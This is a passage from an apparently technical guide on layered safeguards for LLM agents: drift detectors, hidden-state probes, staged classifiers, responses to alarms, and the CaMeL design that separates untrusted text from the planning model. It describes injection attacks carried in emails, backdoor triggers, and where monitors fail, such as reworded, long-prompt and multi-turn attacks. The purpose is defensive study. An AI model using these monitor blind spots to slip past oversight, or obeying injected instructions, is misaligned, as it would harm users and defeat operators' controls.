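| Backdoor with a natural trigger | Expected: missed | Measured for fixed replies (ConfGuard): 94–99.8% | Expected: missed | Measured: 91–99% on average |
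| Ordinary requests in one account | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Untested across turns | Expected: missed |
| Ordinary requests across unlinkable accounts | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed |
| False purpose in an honest user's words | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed |
| Harm that begins after the check | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Measured on whole agent runs (DriftNet): 98.5% | Expected: missed |
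| Instruction in an image | Expected: missed | Untested | Expected: missed | Measured (MTK): AUROC 0.92–0.94 |
| Instruction in speech | Expected: missed | Untested | Expected: missed | Untested |

The percentages were measured on different models and attacks, and at different false-positive rates, so they can't be used to rank the signals. Min and colleagues, for example, tested each type of threat on only one benchmark.

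### Filling in a cell for a particular system

Published results belong under "expected" in an operator's table because they come from someone else's model and traffic. For example, a library whose assistant reads members' emails and renews loans might want to test LCF against injections that fit this task.

1. Define the harm and when it becomes irreversible. Here, the assistant gives a member's address to a stranger, and the harm is done when it sends the email.
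2. List everything the detector reads before that moment. If a harmful case and an honest one would give it identical input, mark the cell "expected: missed" and stop.
3. Write down how the detector should fail if its assumption is wrong. Pratap and colleagues recorded their predictions before they looked at the results, which makes it harder to explain a failure away.
4. Build pairs of emails that differ only in what makes one harmful. An email asking the assistant to send a reading list to a named colleague could be paired with one asking it to send the member's address.
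5. Run both versions at the threshold used in service, and record which attacks the assistant obeys.
6. Compare the detection rate for successful attacks with the false-positive rate for their harmless partners.

If LCF flags 24 of 200 successful attacks (12%) and 22 of the 200 harmless partners (11%), the difference is well within chance, and there is no evidence that LCF responds to the harm. If it flags 150 of the attacks and the same 22 partners, it does separate these examples.

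The library should record the result with the model version, the threshold and the number of pairs. It should also test at least one attack spread over several turns, because in Pratap and colleagues' audit, single-prompt results did not predict multi-turn results. A cell goes back to "untested" when the model changes or the assistant gains a new tool.

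## Combining drift detectors with other safeguards

An operator whose coverage table shows gaps may want to add a second detector. It helps only if it catches attacks the first one misses, and it adds false alarms of its own.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of legitimate requests, and the operator acts when either one raises an alarm. The pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks if their misses are independent, but 10%, the same as one detector alone, if both miss the same attacks. If their false alarms are independent, the false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

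The operator could instead act only when both detectors raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, this cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01% but lowers the detection rate to 81%.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers these cases. If the detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

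joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% and their misses have correlation ρ, their joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ, or 4.6% when ρ is 0.4.

Adding a second detector raises the number of false alarms, so the pair should be compared with a single detector whose threshold has been lowered to give the same false-positive rate. If the scores for attacks and normal inputs form bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate catches about 94% at 1.99%. The second detector is therefore worth adding only if the pair misses fewer than 6% of attacks, which requires the correlation between the two detectors' misses to be below about 0.56.

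### Measuring the overlap

An operator can measure how much two detectors' misses overlap by running both on the same attacks, at the thresholds used in service, and counting the attacks that both miss. If each detector misses 10% of 200 attacks, they should both miss about two of the same attacks if their misses are independent, and 20 if their misses overlap completely. Counting the legitimate requests that both flag shows how much their false alarms overlap.

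Yang (2026) did this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | About 8 | 7 |
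| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | About 6 | 29 |

The second judge still cut misses from 59 to 29, but the rules cut them to seven, despite being less accurate on their own. Choosing a judge from another company did not reliably reduce the overlap. Improving one safeguard also does not always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but caught no action that any panel of three judges had let through.

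These results come from fixed examples, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards. On a harder set of risky code snippets from another team, the rules missed 431 of 558, and their misses overlapped more with the judges' misses. An operator has to measure how much the misses of a text rule and a hidden-state detector overlap on the relevant attacks, even if the two look very different.

Two detectors' misses can also be highly correlated because neither detector blocks any attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B and tested each one on the same 800 attack prompts. A perplexity-style filter and a classifier reading an early layer blocked none of them, so their misses matched perfectly. A classifier reading a middle layer had an AUROC of 0.93 on plain harmful and harmless prompts but blocked none of the 100 prompts optimised against it. Running the same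 prompts without any safeguard makes such failures easy to see.

Even careful measurements of each safeguard may not predict how well the safeguards work together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six safeguards, the attacks succeeded on 57% of harmful requests, although the separate results for each safeguard had implied 47%. Adding a seventh safeguard, a separate guard model, reduced the rate to 2%, but the rate was 3% with the guard model alone.

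False refusals also rose. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones were refused in at least one test. The full stack refused 83. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the system instructions, which can affect the model's answer and other detectors' readings. An operator should therefore calibrate a drift detector with the other safeguards already running.

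### A cheap check before an expensive one

An operator can run a detector that uses little compute on every request, then use its results to decide which requests need a more compute-intensive check. For example, the first stage could be the detector from the earlier million-request example, with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, and the second stage could have a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

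| | Attacks | Legitimate requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Passed to the second stage | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Flagged by the second stage | About 86 | About 50 | About 136 |

About 63% of the final alarms are real, and the resource-intensive check runs on only 5% of requests. The detection rate is lower, however, because the second stage never receives the five attacks that the first stage misses.

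The last row assumes that the two stages make independent errors. This assumption has little effect on the number of attacks caught, which stays between 85 and 90 however the stages' misses overlap, but it greatly affects the number of false alarms. The second stage would flag about 1,000 legitimate requests if it ran on all traffic. If the first stage also flagged all 1,000, they would all become final false alarms, and precision would fall from 63% to about 8%. Such overlap is plausible because a harmless question on a dangerous subject can mislead both stages. The operator should therefore measure the second stage's false-positive rate on requests that the first stage has flagged.

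A drift detector could serve as the first stage, where its false alarms would only add computation. At its usual false-positive rate of about 15%, LCF would send roughly 150,000 of the million requests to the second stage.

### How Anthropic and Google do it

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described staged systems that begin with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. The probes add little computation because the model has already computed those states. Both companies trained their probes on labelled examples of harmful and harmless use, so the probes are not pure anomaly detectors, and their results do not show how well a detector fitted only to normal traffic would perform.

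*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states throughout each exchange. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm. When the running score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and this classifier at 45%.

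The researchers found that errors were more independent between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of safeguard complement each other better than similar ones.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's work on detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. A probe reads hidden states from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes the prompt. The system passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for a decision. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini products.

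| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe reads | The prompt and the answer as it develops | The prompt |
| Second stage | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction |
| Share sent to the second stage | About 5.5% | About 8% in one configuration |
| Computing cost | 3.5% of the previous system's | As low as about 1/50 of using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
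| Effect on ordinary use | 0.05% of live queries flagged | Probe alone flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security prompts |
| Red-teaming | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | Probe alone missed 42% of reworded attacks |

The two sets of error rates are not comparable. Anthropic's 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on live traffic and includes any real attacks in that traffic, while Google's figures come from test collections and cover only the first stage.

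Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. They found one attack that obtained detailed answers to most of the eight target questions, but none that worked on all eight. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is better than its predecessors. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts in this test would yield 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the main red-teaming programme fully broke an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

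In Google's results, a probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The probe Google chose, which takes the highest average over any ten-token window, missed 3%. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the scores from a short harmful passage, as it does in a perplexity filter.

The chosen probe did worse on attacks that developed over several turns, missing 26%, and on those that another model had reworded, missing 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks. The rewording did not use feedback from the probe, so a determined attacker might do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also report wide error bars for the combined system, so its advantage in accuracy over a language model alone is uncertain, though its saving in cost is much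 clearer.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

An alarm can trigger a block, a request for confirmation, a stronger check or just an entry in a log. The right choice depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log it for review | An analyst's time | The harm may happen before anyone reads the log |
| Send it to a stronger check | Computation and a short delay | The stronger check may miss the attack too |
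| Ask the user to confirm | An interruption | People may approve by habit, and the user may be the attacker |
| Block it | A legitimate task fails | The block tells an attacker that the detector noticed |

Suppose p is the probability that an alarm is a real attack, H is the harm that a block would prevent, and C is the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Blocking is worthwhile on average if:

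p × H > (1 − p) × C

If an attack does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block, blocking is justified only when p, the probability that an alarm is a real attack, exceeds about 1%. The first stage in the example has a precision of 0.19%, so its alarms should lead to a further check. Precision after the second stage is 63%, which is high enough to justify blocking. If an attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and even first-stage alarms justify a block when no second check is available.

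People who are asked to confirm an action may not read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their normal prompts. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

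The testers and the classifier also missed many of the same commands. The classifier allowed 116, and the testers stopped only six of those, so both missed 110, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. The company also has an interest in showing that its automated mode works. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to save confirmation for rare alarms.

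Evaluations can hide this problem by counting every referral to a person as a success. One of Yang's judges approved 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and referred 47 to a human reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer stops all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer stops none. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the miss rate would be about 8.7%.

When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent can continue the task by looking for a safer route or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. This limits how long an agent can keep trying alternatives, but it then relies on human attention, which the study found to be weak.

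### Limits that hold when detection fails

Even when an attack gives every detector the same input as honest use, an operator can limit what the attack achieves. If the library assistant in the last section has no permission to send members' addresses outside the library, a deceptive email cannot make it do so, whatever the drift score. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software for its coding agent applies some limits this way. It checks rules that forbid an action before it consults the classifier, so a mistake by the classifier cannot override them.

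Simple permissions are too coarse for an agent that must both read untrusted text and send messages. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, separates the two jobs. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Dana's address in an email and send her a reading list.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the list.
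2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, it checks the data against the operator's rules, such as a rule that the recipient must be a known contact.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the planning model never receives that instruction, and the program has no step to carry it out. The email could still supply a false address, which is why the fourth step matters.

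*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested the design on systems in which one agent gives tasks to others. Injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL. The researchers set no rules for the fourth step, so the improvement came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

The protection failed when one agent included text from a database in its instructions to another. The second agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and changed its plan. A revised version sends instructions and untrusted data separately, and no injections succeeded against it in the same benchmark. The guarantee therefore depends on tracking where data came from throughout the system, including at every handover between agents.

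Agents complete fewer tasks under this design. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss with their revised version tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the original single-agent design's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The loss is likely to be larger when a document must determine the agent's next step. For example, an agent told to follow the instructions in a support ticket cannot write its full plan before reading the ticket. An operator should test the design on such tasks before adopting it.

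CaMeL also does nothing about a user who asks for something harmful, and it cannot prevent an injected sentence from making a summary false. Those cases still require detectors. Detectors can also work with permissions. For example, an alarm could suspend an agent's right to send messages while still letting it read and draft, so a false alarm would delay an email instead of stopping the whole task.
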